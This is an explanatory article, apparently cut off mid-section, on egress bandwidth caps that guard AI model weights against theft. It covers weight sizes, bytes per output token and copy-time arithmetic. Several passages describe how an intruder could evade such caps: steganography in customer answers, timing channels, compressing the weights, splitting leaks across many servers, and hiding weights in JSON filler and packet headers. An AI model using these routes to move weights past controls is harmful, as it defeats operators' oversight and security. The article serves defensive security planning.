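# How much text AI inference fleets send out, compared with the size of the model's weights

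## What an output cap is and why the size of the weights matters

An output cap is a limit on how much data can leave a protected computer network. For a company that runs a large language model, the most important thing to protect in that network is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards and without having paid for the training. The weights of a leading model take up hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes, while the text it produces takes a few bytes per word. An output cap relies on that difference. The operator sets the limit high enough to let customers' answers through, but low enough that sending out a copy of the weights would take months or years. Whether one limit can do both can be worked out from a few quantities with simple arithmetic.

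### What a serving node holds and what it sends

A language model is a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers, set during training, that go into them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a model, once you have its weights, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time. Someone who steals the weights therefore avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model.

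The model takes in and produces text in units called tokens. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, about four characters of English. Three words are roughly four tokens.

Inference, the running of a trained model, has two phases. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt in one parallel pass. In decode, they produce the answer one token at a time. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, then a sampling routine picks one token and adds it to the text before the calculation repeats. Prefill is typically three to ten times faster per token, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). For an output cap, the more important difference is that only the tokens from decode need to leave the building, since the customer already has the prompt.

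The machine that does this work is a serving node, usually a box with eight AI chips, though in some installations a rack of 72 chips serves as one unit. All the nodes that serve one model for one provider make up a fleet. Both phases use the weights at every step, so each node (or each group of nodes that share one copy) must keep them loaded in memory while it serves customers. It also needs a connection to the outside world to send customers their answers. Data leaving the protected network is called egress, and data entering it is called ingress.

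Inference servers are awkward to defend because they must stay connected to a network to answer the public, whereas a backup copy of the weights can sit on a machine with no network connection. RAND lists the need for constant online availability among its basic assumptions about the problem.

The outgoing connection can at least be narrow. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured traffic between two machines for a different purpose, which was to find out whether an outside inspector could use a bandwidth limit to confirm that a cluster was serving customers and not training a new model. Traffic between the machines averaged about 1 GB per second in training and about 10 KB per second in inference, roughly 100,000 times less. The gap arises because machines in training must keep exchanging corrections to the weights, while each copy of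 the model in inference answers its own prompts and needs nothing from the other copies. The test machines had only two chips each, but the same reason applies to large clusters. One inference run did exceed the proposed limit of 1 MB per second, while the weights were being loaded onto the chips. A cap on outgoing traffic alone would not affect that transfer, because the weights are coming in.

### The core argument

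If only X bytes can leave a network, no intruder can take more than X bytes out of it, even with complete control of the servers. The intruder can encrypt the weights, cut them into pieces, or hide them inside ordinary answers to customers (steganography), but every stolen byte still counts towards the cap. Enforcing the cap only requires counting bytes, while defences that look for suspicious content have to distinguish stolen fragments from genuine answers. Rinberg and colleagues note that good steganography can hide almost as many bits as the randomness of the text allows.

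In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt describes the extreme case, in which attackers have "totally compromised" the inference servers but still cannot get the weights out, while the company goes on selling access to the model as before. He favours upload limits partly because enforcing them is relatively simple compared with keeping a capable state out of every computer in a data centre.

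An output cap can protect hardly any secret other than the weights, because most are too small. If a company's source code comes to 100 MB, someone could send it all out through a cap of 100 KB per second in about 17 minutes. An executive's emails would take about as long, and a password would take almost no time. A cap low enough to stop these leaks would also hinder the company's own work. Nor can a cap protect much of what an AI developer knows about making the weights. RAND points out that an engineer could memorize a model's architecture, the plan by which the weights fit together. According to a later RAND report, algorithmic insights can leak through conversations or visible screens.

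Cryptographers have tried to give other secrets the same advantage. Champion, Waters and Wu (2025) describe "big-key" cryptography, in which designers make a key so large that an intruder cannot steal it undetected. The drawback is that the rightful user has to store the huge key on every device. AI developers need no extra storage because the model's weights are already enormous.

The argument is close to a tautology, but its premise is hard to make true. The intruder must not be able to control the device that enforces the cap, so a software setting on a hacked server is not enough. The cap must also cover every way data can leave. Greenblatt mentions the timing of messages, which can carry information without adding a byte, and storage devices that someone carries out. An intruder may also be able to shrink the weights before sending them, so the relevant size is that of the smallest copy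 worth having. Greenblatt concedes that no output cap stops someone who controls the servers from running the model there, unmonitored.

### The quantities

Six quantities are enough for all the arithmetic.

| Quantity | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| W | size of the weights | bytes |
| b | bytes per token: the data one output token takes at the point of counting | bytes per token |
| R | output rate | tokens per second |
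| C | the cap, as a rate | bytes per second |
| W/C | copy time: how long one full copy of the weights takes to leave at the rate C | seconds |
| C/(R × b) | headroom, with R × b at its highest legitimate value | a plain ratio |

The value of b depends on the encoding. It is about 4 for plain English text at one byte per character, and lower for more compact encodings. The extra data sent with text over a network raises it.

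Suppose W is 1 TB, or 10¹² bytes. An ordinary 1 Gbit/s network link carries 125 million bytes per second, so the copy time is 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. A cap of 100 KB per second raises the copy time to 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. At 4 bytes per token, the cap also reduces the maximum legitimate output from about 31 million tokens per second to 25,000.

The cap C cannot be lower than the peak value of R × b without cutting customers off, so the copy time cannot be longer than W divided by that peak. A provider who wants a longer copy time has to make the output smaller or serve fewer people.

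We can also use the formula to check published claims. RAND writes that limiting each set of login credentials to 100 tokens per second would likely stretch the theft of all the weights to months. At 4 bytes per token, that limit is 400 bytes per second, so stealing 1 TB through one account would take about 79 years. RAND's estimate of months is about right if the thief uses a few hundred accounts at once.

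C has to mean the total across every line out of the protected network, because a separate limit on each server would also be multiplied by the number of servers. Rinberg and colleagues imagine an attacker who has broken into 10,000 servers and has each one leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, which is 100 MB per server for a 1 TB model. If the 100 KB per second in the example above applied to each server separately, copying the weights would take 17 minutes instead of 116 days.

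A cap can also be a quota, which limits the total number of bytes sent over a period. Over a day, 100 KB per second adds up to 8.64 GB. A daily quota of 8.64 GB gives the same long-run copy time as that rate and lets traffic surge at busy hours, but it also lets an intruder send the whole day's allowance in one burst.

W/C is pessimistic in one respect, because it is calculated as if the intruder had the whole allowance. Customers would be using part of it, and somebody would notice if their answers stopped arriving. Greenblatt guesses that an intruder could use only a small fraction of the traffic without visibly degrading the model's answers.

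Rinberg and colleagues sort thefts by what defenders can do before the copy is complete. A very fast leak ends before anyone can intervene. One that lasts days or weeks gives a response team the chance to find and stop it. If it takes months or years, the stolen model may have lost its value by the time the last piece arrives. A longer copy time therefore helps mainly when someone is looking for the leak or the model loses value quickly.

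### Bits and bytes

Network speeds are usually in bits per second, and file sizes are in bytes. A byte is eight bits. The abbreviations differ only in the case of one letter (Gb for gigabits, GB for gigabytes), and confusing them makes a calculated copy time wrong by a factor of eight.

Rinberg and colleagues very probably wrote gigabits where they meant gigabytes in one example. They describe a 1 TB model with "1000Gb" of traffic per day and say that copying it would take about one day, or more than 200 days with their detection scheme. But 1,000 gigabits is 125 gigabytes, so copying 1 TB would take eight days, or more than 1,600 with the scheme. Their figure of one day is right only if they meant gigabytes, and elsewhere in the paper they refer to "hundreds of gigabytes per day" passing in and out of providers' data centres.

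RAND's report contains a similar error. It suggests an interface that returns at most 400 KB per hour to a researcher, and describes this as about 100 bits per second. But 400 KB per hour is 111 bytes, or nearly 900 bits, per second. Here too, the number is about right if "bits" is changed to "bytes".

It is safest to convert everything to bytes before dividing. Decimal prefixes (1 KB = 1,000 bytes, 1 TB = 10¹² bytes) keep the arithmetic easy. Some software counts in powers of two, which makes its terabyte about 10 per cent larger, but this difference is small compared with the factor of eight between bits and bytes.

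### Where the idea comes from

The proposal in its present form dates from 6 February 2024, when Greenblatt (2024) published an essay originally titled *Preventing exfiltration via upload limits seems promising*, the year after an interim RAND report on securing weights. He said that he is not a security expert and that he wrote the post in about four hours, after some 30 to 50 hours of thinking and talking about the subject. He gave the scheme about a 25 per cent chance of keeping the weights in, at fairly low cost, against anyone who does not get past the data centre's physical security, and about a 60 per cent chance of being a useful line of defence without strong guarantees. His case depended heavily on his estimate that a top model's lifetime output would exceed the model's own size by no more than a few orders of magnitude.

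RAND's final report followed that spring and was announced in *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), a RAND newsletter of 30 May. The report defines five security levels, from protection against amateurs up to protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and includes limits on output from the third level upwards. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful and easy to reconcile with normal business, while others held that they do not work and would badly damage legitimate use. The effect on legitimate use can at least be calculated, since it depends on how large peak R × b is compared with W.

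In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in place, along with other new protections for its Claude Opus 4 model. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and is named after the highest of RAND's security levels, issued a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft makes a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth the "hard cap" that should hold when other defences fail. The cap depends on the models being substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Under the draft, an operator needs other controls where they are not.

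## How many bytes a model's weights take up

Of the six quantities in the copy-time arithmetic, W is the easiest to calculate. Each number in the weights, known as a parameter, takes up a certain number of bits, so the size in bytes is

W = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

The developer chooses how many bits to store each parameter in. More bits record a parameter more exactly, just as 3.14159 is a more exact value of pi than 3.1. Rounding the parameters to fewer bits, which engineers call quantization, makes the model smaller and a little less exact. A parameter takes two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits.

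The Chinese company DeepSeek lists 671 billion parameters for its V3 series, and its reasoning model R1 is the same size. The three formats give:

- 16 bits: 671 billion × 16 / 8 = 1,342 GB
- 8 bits: 671 billion × 8 / 8 = 671 GB
- 4 bits: 671 billion × 4 / 8 = 335.5 GB

DeepSeek released V3 and R1 mainly in 8-bit form, so each normally takes up about 671 GB. They are a convenient reference case because at 8 bits per parameter, a model's size in gigabytes equals its parameter count in billions.

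### Checking the formula against real files

Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for anyone to download, records what each model's files contain. Its record for *GLM-5.3*, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, lists 751,226,191,872 parameters at 8 bits, 2,103,729,152 at 16 bits and 19,456 at 32 bits. By the formula, these take up 755,433,728,000 bytes. The recorded storage is 755,681,496,428 bytes, which is 0.03 per cent more, probably because it includes file headers and small extra files such as the vocabulary.

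Files in 4-bit formats exceed the formula by more. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the file also has to store a scale factor for each small group of parameters. In MXFP4, a common 4-bit format, 32 parameters share one 8-bit scale factor, which adds 0.25 bits per parameter. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026), a paper on running such models with ordinary integer arithmetic, lists MXFP4 at 4.25 bits per parameter.

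Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses this format. Its weights would take up 1.4 TB at 4 bits each, or 1.49 TB at 4.25 bits. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the actual size on Hugging Face as 1.56 TB. It is probably larger than 1.49 TB because Moonshot AI kept parts of the model at higher precision. The settings in *kimi-k3*, a miniature version for testing software, apply the 4-bit format to by far the largest share of the weights, but not to all of them.

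Units can cause a bigger error than scale factors. CAMEL-AI's *GLM-5.3-W4A8*, a third-party 4-bit copy of GLM-5.3, lists the official model's size as "704 GB" in one place and 703.7 GiB in another. A GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7 per cent more than a decimal gigabyte, so 703.7 GiB equals the 756 GB that Hugging Face records.

### Current open-weight models

The largest models with downloadable weights now have between about 750 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. "Active" parameters are the ones the model uses to produce a given token.

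| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Storage format | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | mostly 4 bits | 1.56 TB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6–1.7 trillion | 49 billion | mostly 4 bits, the rest mainly 8 | 0.85–0.90 TB (calculated) |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 8 bits (assumed) | 1.05 TB (calculated) |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | mostly 8 bits | 1.02 TB (calculated) |
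| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | about 40 billion | almost all 8 bits | 756 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3/R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | mostly 8 bits | 671 GB (calculated) |

DeepSeek's Chinese model card lists 1.6 trillion parameters for V4 Pro. For the August 2026 version, NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813-NVFP4* (2026) lists 1.65 trillion, and the research firm SemiAnalysis reports that the model card lists 1.7 trillion. The calculated size is slightly low because it assumes 4.25 bits for every parameter, and some take more.

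Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives the model's parameter counts, but 8 bits per parameter is an assumption based on its predecessor's format. At 4 bits, the weights would take up about half as much space. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* describes the predecessor of the company's current MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which may differ in size. The active parameter count for GLM-5.3 comes from *GLM-5* (2026), which lists GLM-5.2, an earlier model with the same base, at 744 billion parameters in total and 40 billion active. The extra 9 billion parameters in the GLM-5.3 files probably belong to an additional layer that helps the model write faster.

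An estimate of a model's size from its parameter count can be off by a factor of two or more if it ignores the storage format. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, had a trillion parameters and took up 958.52 GB (Willison, 2025, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*). Four months later, the company released a version with the same number of parameters in a native 4-bit format (Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*). By the formula, that version needs only about 500 GB, plus the scale factors, so an intruder could copy it out in little more than half the time under the same cap.

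### Total and active parameters

All the models in the table are mixtures of experts. Most of their layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router. For each token, the router scores the experts, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores. A layer of Kimi K3 has 896 experts to choose from and runs 16 of them for each token, plus two shared experts that run for every token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a variation in which the first few layers choose experts by a fixed rule based on the token instead of scoring them.

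The active parameters largely determine how fast the model runs. Each one costs roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. For Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, that makes about 208 billion operations, where a model that used all 2.8 trillion would need 5.6 trillion. (The saving in memory traffic is smaller when a node serves many customers at once, because their tokens go to different experts and the chips end up reading most of the weights anyway.)

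The size of the weights depends on the model's total number of parameters. Each token may need different experts, so a serving node has to hold all of them, and a thief who wants a fully working model has to copy all of them. A thief who copied only the 104 billion parameters that Kimi K3 uses for one token would have a model that failed on the next token.

An output cap is considerably more effective when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Kimi K3 has 27 times as many parameters as a conventional model with 104 billion, all of them active, but needs about the same amount of computation per token. If both models used the same storage format and sent out the same number of tokens, copying Kimi K3 out through the tightest possible cap would take 27 times as long. Some of that advantage may disappear if cheap tokens lead customers to use more of them, since the cap would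 then have to be higher.

Cheap inference also helps anyone who steals the model. The thief still needs enough memory to hold all the weights, but a single machine can have that much. CAMEL-AI ran the official 8-bit version of GLM-5.3 on one eight-chip node with about 1,128 GB of memory in total.

### Closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter counts or file sizes of their leading models, so outsiders have to guess. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each for a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-4, which comes to 3.6 TB. OpenAI has not confirmed the parameter count, and GPT-4 dates from 2023.

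Even if the parameter count is correct, the size of the weights also depends on how many bits are used to store each parameter. The same model would take up 1.8 TB at 8 bits and 0.9 TB at 4 bits. Brown and colleagues, citing RAND's 2024 report, say that providers commonly serve models at a half or a quarter of their original size.

Moonshot AI reports that its open model Kimi K3, whose weights take up 1.56 TB, scores 67.5 on the programming test DeepSWE, against 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite the similar scores, the closed models could be several times larger or smaller. A range of 0.5 to 4 TB for a leading closed model seems reasonable, but it is only an estimate based on the sizes of open models and the guess about GPT-4.

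The operator of a closed model does not have this problem, because it can check the size on its own disks. An outsider judging whether a company's cap is tight enough should start from the low end of the range, because overestimating W makes the cap look safer than it is.

### The smallest copy worth stealing

A defender should calculate copy time from the size of the smallest useful copy, not the size of the files on disk. An intruder can copy fewer bytes by rounding the weights further, choosing a smaller model, or perhaps taking only part of the weights.

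Model weights are routinely rounded to fewer bits. JANGQ-AI's *GLM-5.3-FP8* gives the size of GLM-5.3 as about 1.5 TB at 16 bits and 756 GB at 8 bits. CAMEL-AI's 4-bit copy takes up 372.3 GiB, or about 400 GB. CAMEL-AI compared it with the 8-bit original on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, with four attempts at each. The 4-bit copy scored 90.28 per cent and the original 89.65 per cent, a difference of about five answers in 792, which is well within chance. In a test of predicting unfamiliar text, the average error was 0.8929 for the original and 0.8940 for the 4-bit copy. CAMEL-AI ran these tests on its own product, and neither test covers the long programming jobs for which customers pay most. Even so, the results give little reason to think that the 4-bit copy would be much less useful to a thief.

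An intruder may not have to round the weights, because the company may already have done so to leave more of each node's memory free for customers' conversations. In CAMEL-AI's tests, the 4-bit copy roughly doubled the text one node could keep in memory, from 608,000 to 1.26 million tokens. Developers also publish low-precision versions. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* recommends the 8-bit version for one node of newer NVIDIA chips and the 4-bit version for a node of older ones. If a company keeps a 16-bit master copy but serves customers from 4-bit copies, the 4-bit size is the relevant one for its serving network.

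A thief would save less space by rounding Kimi K3's weights than by rounding a 16-bit model's. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onwards, so its 1.56 TB size on Hugging Face already reflects the saving from going from 16 bits to 4.

Providers also tend to offer several models, and an upload cap that covers all of them should be judged by how long it would take to copy the smallest one worth stealing. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.2, yet the cloud provider Vultr claims that it performs better. At 8 bits per parameter, it would take up 320 GB. DeepSeek's V4 Flash has less than a fifth as many parameters as V4 Pro. According to DeepSeek's figures for the base versions, before fine-tuning, V4 Flash scores 88.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and V4 Pro scores 90.1. On the harder MMLU-Pro,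 they score 68.3 and 73.5. Many thieves would accept the lower scores for a model they could copy in a fifth of the time. The trend towards smaller models is one of the objections to upload limits in general.

It is an open question whether an incomplete set of weights is useful. Brown and colleagues assume, without testing this, that part of a model is far less valuable than the whole. That is less obvious for a mixture of experts, because each token uses only a few experts. In GLM-5.3, the experts that the router chooses among account for about 734 billion of the 753 billion parameters. If the model still worked acceptably without a third of those experts, the smallest useful copy would be about a third smaller. A cautious operator would assume that even a partial copy could be valuable to a thief.

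### How far the weights might shrink

Brown and colleagues claim that an attacker could make the weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss. Their evidence comes mainly from models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

The low end of that range has some support. At 1.15 bits per parameter, about 14 times fewer than 16 bits, the smaller model's score on MMLU fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell much further, from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at 1.52 bits, on a test where guessing earns about 25 per cent. The two tests were set up differently, which may explain some of the gap.

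The high end has much less evidence behind it, and that evidence comes from a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues measured how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, but they lacked the resources to fully evaluate what the model could still do. Their MMLU scores do not support their suggestion that larger models may be easier to compress, though it may still be true. Their largest model had less than a tenth of the parameters of GLM-5.3, and none of the models they name was a mixture of experts. It would be rash to assume either that a leading model can be compressed 100-fold and still be worth stealing or that 4 bits is the limit.

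With a cap of 100 KB per second, dividing W by 4 and by 16 gives these copy times, with the bits left per parameter in brackets:

| Weights | Full copy | W divided by 4 | W divided by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3/R1: 671 GB at 8 bits | 78 days | 19 days (2 bits) | 4.9 days (0.5 bits) |
| Kimi K3: 1.56 TB at about 4.5 bits | 181 days | 45 days (1.1 bits) | 11 days (0.3 bits) |
| GPT-4-like model: 3.6 TB at 16 bits (assumed) | 417 days | 104 days (4 bits) | 26 days (1 bit) |

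Shrinking a model to a quarter of its size is routine if it starts at 16 bits per parameter, since the result is an ordinary 4-bit copy. It is speculative for Kimi K3, which would be left with about 1.1 bits per parameter. That is roughly the level at which the 1.5-billion-parameter model held up, but below the level at which the 7-billion-parameter model lost 22 points. The factors of 16 to 100 are relative to 16-bit weights, so applying them to a file already at 8 or 4 bits counts part of the saving twice.

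It is safer to choose a number of bits per parameter and put it into the formula. Four bits is well established, and one bit is a cautious assumption for a defender. At one bit per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's weights would take up 84 GB and could be sent out in 9.7 days at 100 KB per second. Kimi K3's would take up 350 GB and need about 41 days at the same rate.

A defender can restore the original transfer time only by lowering the cap by the same factor. For a copy of DeepSeek-V3 at a sixteenth of its 8-bit size to still take 78 days to send out, the cap would have to fall from 100 KB to 6.25 KB per second. At 4 bytes per token, that would reduce the capacity for customers' answers from 25,000 tokens per second to about 1,560.

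## How many bytes one token of output takes

The calculations so far have used 4 bytes per token, which is about right for plain English text. But the same token can take up anywhere from a quarter of a byte to several hundred bytes, depending on its form when it passes the device that counts the bytes. A cap has to be higher than the peak output in that form, so the form affects the copy time as directly as the size of the weights does.

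DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, a manual for programmers who connect their software to the company's models, prints the whole data stream for a short answer, "Hello! 👋 How can I help you today?" This answer can be followed through four forms. The text arrives in ten pieces, apparently one token each ("Hello", "!", the waving hand, "How" and so on). DeepSeek bills for 11 tokens, and the extra one is probably an invisible marker that ends the answer. The figures below are based on ten tokens.

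### Plain text

UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, takes one byte for each English letter, space or punctuation mark and up to four for other characters. The sample answer has 33 one-byte characters and one four-byte emoji, so it takes 37 bytes, or 3.7 bytes per token.

The ratio varies with the kind of text and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Shivendu (2026), in *Token-Native Storage*, compared the size of text in UTF-8 with its size as a list of token numbers, using three generations of OpenAI's tokenizers. Multiplying his ratios by the two or three bytes he used per number gives the bytes of text per token:

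| Text | r50k (50,257 tokens) | cl100k (100,277 tokens) | o200k (200,019 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Python code | 2.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Hindi Wikipedia | 1.7 | 2.6 | 7.7 |

Between the oldest tokenizer and the newest, English hardly changes, but Hindi goes from 1.7 to 7.7 bytes per token. A Hindi character takes three bytes in UTF-8, so the oldest tokenizer needed more than one token for a typical character, while the newest fits two or three characters into each token. The text takes up the same number of bytes with either tokenizer, but the newest uses fewer tokens. A provider that estimates its traffic from token counts therefore needs the bytes-per-token figure for its own tokenizer and mix of languages.

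*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) reports somewhat lower medians of 4.17 bytes per token for English encyclopedia articles, 3.69 for Python code and 3.36 for C++ code. For encyclopedia articles in other languages, the median is 3.38. Unusual text can fall well outside this range. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) compares ten tokenizers and finds that, for most of them, a token of an essay or of code holds nearly ten times as much text as a token of emoji. For a service that mostly writes English and code, 4 bytes per token is a reasonable round number.

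### The token's number

Inside the serving node, a token is a number giving its position in the model's vocabulary. A number with V possible values needs log₂ V bits, where log₂ V is how many times you double 1 to reach V. That is 16.6 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 16.99 for 130,000. A fixed length of 17 bits is enough for any vocabulary in that range, since 17 bits can represent 131,072 values. A vocabulary of 200,000 needs 18.

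The ten tokens of the sample answer take up 17 bits each, for a total of 170 bits, or about 21 bytes. That is 2.1 bytes per token, a little over half the size of the plain text.

Software usually handles whole bytes, which loses some of the saving. Two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens, too few for most current models, so Shivendu stores each token's number in three bytes. The sample answer then takes 30 bytes. Standard four-byte integers would bring it to 40 bytes, slightly more than the text it replaces.

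### Information content

A fixed-length code uses 17 bits for every token, even though some tokens are much more likely than others. After "How can I help you", the next token is very probably "today" and almost certainly not "giraffe". A code that gives short labels to likely tokens and long labels to unlikely ones uses fewer bits on average.

The ideal length of the label for a token with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. A token with a probability of one half needs 1 bit, one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 needs 10 bits, and one with a probability of 90 per cent needs only 0.15 bits. Nobody can send 0.15 bits alone, but arithmetic coding encodes a whole text as a single long number, which takes only slightly more bits than the sum of the ideal lengths.

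Entropy is the average cost per token when the code uses the true probabilities:

H(P) = sum over all tokens x of P(x) × log₂(1/P(x))

If only two tokens can follow, "today" with a probability of 90 per cent and a question mark with 10 per cent, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. No lossless code can use fewer bits on average.

Usually the true probabilities are unknown, and whoever designs the code has to work with estimates, Q. The average cost is then the cross-entropy:

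H(P, Q) = sum over all tokens x of P(x) × log₂(1/Q(x))

Someone who thinks the two tokens are equally likely needs 1 bit per token on average instead of 0.47, and someone who has the probabilities the wrong way round needs 3 bits. Cross-entropy is never lower than entropy, and the two are equal only when the estimates are exactly right. A code that uses no knowledge of language gives an upper bound. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) puts that bound at 16.61 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,277, which is the length of the token's number in bits.

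A language model's own probabilities make good estimates. Tan and colleagues used 80 models in this way on text that first appeared around July 2026, so that the models were unlikely to have seen it in training. They calculated the ideal code length as a percentage of the text's size in UTF-8. Multiplying that percentage by 8 bits and by the bytes per token gives bits per token. These are the results for Gemma-4-31B, the model with the best overall score among the 25 in their main table:

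| Text | Share of UTF-8 size | Bytes of text per token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| English encyclopedia | 6.98% | 4.17 | 2.3 |
| Python code | 4.15% | 3.69 | 1.2 |
| C++ code | 3.16% | 3.36 | 0.85 |

The last column is approximate because it uses median bytes per token, not measurements of Gemma's own tokenizer. English fiction is harder to predict and compresses to 9.17 per cent of its UTF-8 size, or about 3 bits per token if its tokens are as long as the encyclopedia's.

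The averages are so low because many tokens are very easy to predict, such as the second half of a long word, a closing bracket, or a variable name that the programmer has already used five times. If nine tokens in ten have a probability of 90 per cent and the tenth has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the average is 1.1 bits per token. Longer texts also become easier to predict as they go on. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the compressed size of scientific papers, as a share of their UTF-8 size, fell by 1.7 percentage points between the second kilobyte and the later part of the first 32 kilobytes.

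People presumably wrote most of the text that Tan and colleagues collected, but chatbot answers can also be compressed. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues shrank chatbot conversations to between 9 and 18 per cent of the size of their token numbers.

DeepSeek's example does not include token probabilities, so any figure for the information content of the sample answer is an estimate. At 2 bits per token, the answer would contain 20 bits, or 2.5 bytes, which is 0.25 bytes per token. It probably contains less, because it is a stock greeting.

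Information content is a lower limit, unlike the other three forms, and ordinary traffic is far above it. To send text at close to this size, the operator has to compress it with a language model before it reaches the cap, and the receiver needs the same model to decompress it.

### The streamed form

Most chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it. To do this, the server sends a series of small messages, called events, each containing the latest piece of text. Each event is a JSON object, a piece of structured text in which every value has a written label. Programmers find JSON easy to work with, but it is bulky. The event that carries "Hello" in DeepSeek's example breaks down as follows:

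| Part of the event | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The text "Hello" | 5 |
| Prefix that marks a line of data | 6 |
| ID of the answer | 44 |
| Type of object | 33 |
| Time of creation | 21 |
| Name of the model | 25 |
| Fingerprint of the system's configuration | 56 |
| Other labels, brackets and empty fields | 98 |
| Line breaks that end the event | 2 |
| Total | 290 |

The packaging takes 285 bytes for 5 bytes of text. It is identical in all ten text events, including the ID and creation time, so after the first event it gives the customer's software almost no new information. The ten events total 2,887 bytes. An opening event without text, a closing event with billing information, and a final end marker add 762 bytes, which matters only for very short answers.

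Common network protocols add 9 bytes to each event for HTTP/2 (the web's transfer protocol), 22 for the encryption layer TLS, and at least 40 for the packet's addresses and sequence numbers. That makes 71 bytes if each event travels in its own packet, and optional fields or longer addresses can add a few dozen more. With this overhead, the ten text events of the sample answer come to about 3,600 bytes, or 360 bytes per token.

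Customers of DeepSeek and of OpenAI's *Streaming events* interface can request the probability of each output token, along with up to 20 of the most likely tokens at that position. Each entry in that list takes roughly 70 bytes, so a full list would add about 1.4 KB per output token. OpenAI also adds filler to each event by default to make the events more equal in size, because an eavesdropper could otherwise learn something about an encrypted answer from the lengths of its packets.

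Sending several tokens in each event spreads the cost of the packaging. If each event carries k tokens, the size is

b = 3.7 + (285 + 71) / k bytes per token

| Tokens per event | Bytes per token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 360 |
| 2 | 182 |
| 5 | 75 |
| 10 | 39 |
| 50 | 11 |
| 100 | 7 |

Some services already batch a few tokens into each event. Kindo, for example, offers models such as Anthropic's Claude, and an example event in its documentation, *Chat Completions API streaming*, contains the text " the gate;", which is probably three tokens. Batching delays the text slightly. At 50 tokens per second, a customer would see new text every fifth of a second with ten tokens per event, and once a second with 50.

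Customers who do not need to watch the answer appear can receive it all at once. DeepSeek also shows the sample answer in this form. Without indentation, the whole object is 488 bytes, of which 451 are packaging. An answer of 1,000 tokens would need about the same packaging, which is less than half a byte per token. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* has a similar example, with 34 bytes of text in an object of about 576 bytes.

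### The four forms compared

| Form | Sample answer | Bytes per token | Typical range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information content | 2.5 bytes (assuming 2 bits per token) | 0.25 | 0.1–0.4 |
| Token number | 21 bytes | 2.1 | 2–3 |
| Plain text in UTF-8 | 37 bytes | 3.7 | 2–8 |
| Streamed, one token per event | 3,600 bytes | 360 | 7–360, depending on batching |

The largest form is about 1,400 times the size of the smallest, and about 100 times the size of the plain text.

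In the earlier example, a cap of 100 KB per second on plain text allowed 25,000 tokens per second, and copying 1 TB of weights under that cap would take 116 days. If the same service sends each token in its own event and the cap applies to the packets, the cap has to be 9 MB per second to carry the same text. Copying the weights would then take 31 hours.

An intruder who controls the servers could fill any bytes that the cap allows for JSON labels, IDs and packet headers with densely packed weights. OpenAI's filler strings would be especially convenient for hiding weights, because customers' software ignores them and they are supposed to look meaningless. The operator can avoid most of this by counting the output before the packaging is added, provided that the machine that adds it is outside the protected network and never has access to the weights.

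The same factor of 100 applies when estimating a provider's output from its network traffic. A terabyte of outgoing data per day could be 250 billion tokens of plain text or fewer than 3 billion tokens streamed one at a time. Starting from the number of tokens and multiplying by the bytes per token avoids this uncertainty.

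## How much one serving node sends out per second

The remaining quantity in the copy-time formula is R, the number of output tokens per second. For a single serving node, it is the number of requests the node answers at once multiplied by the speed of each answer:

R = N × s

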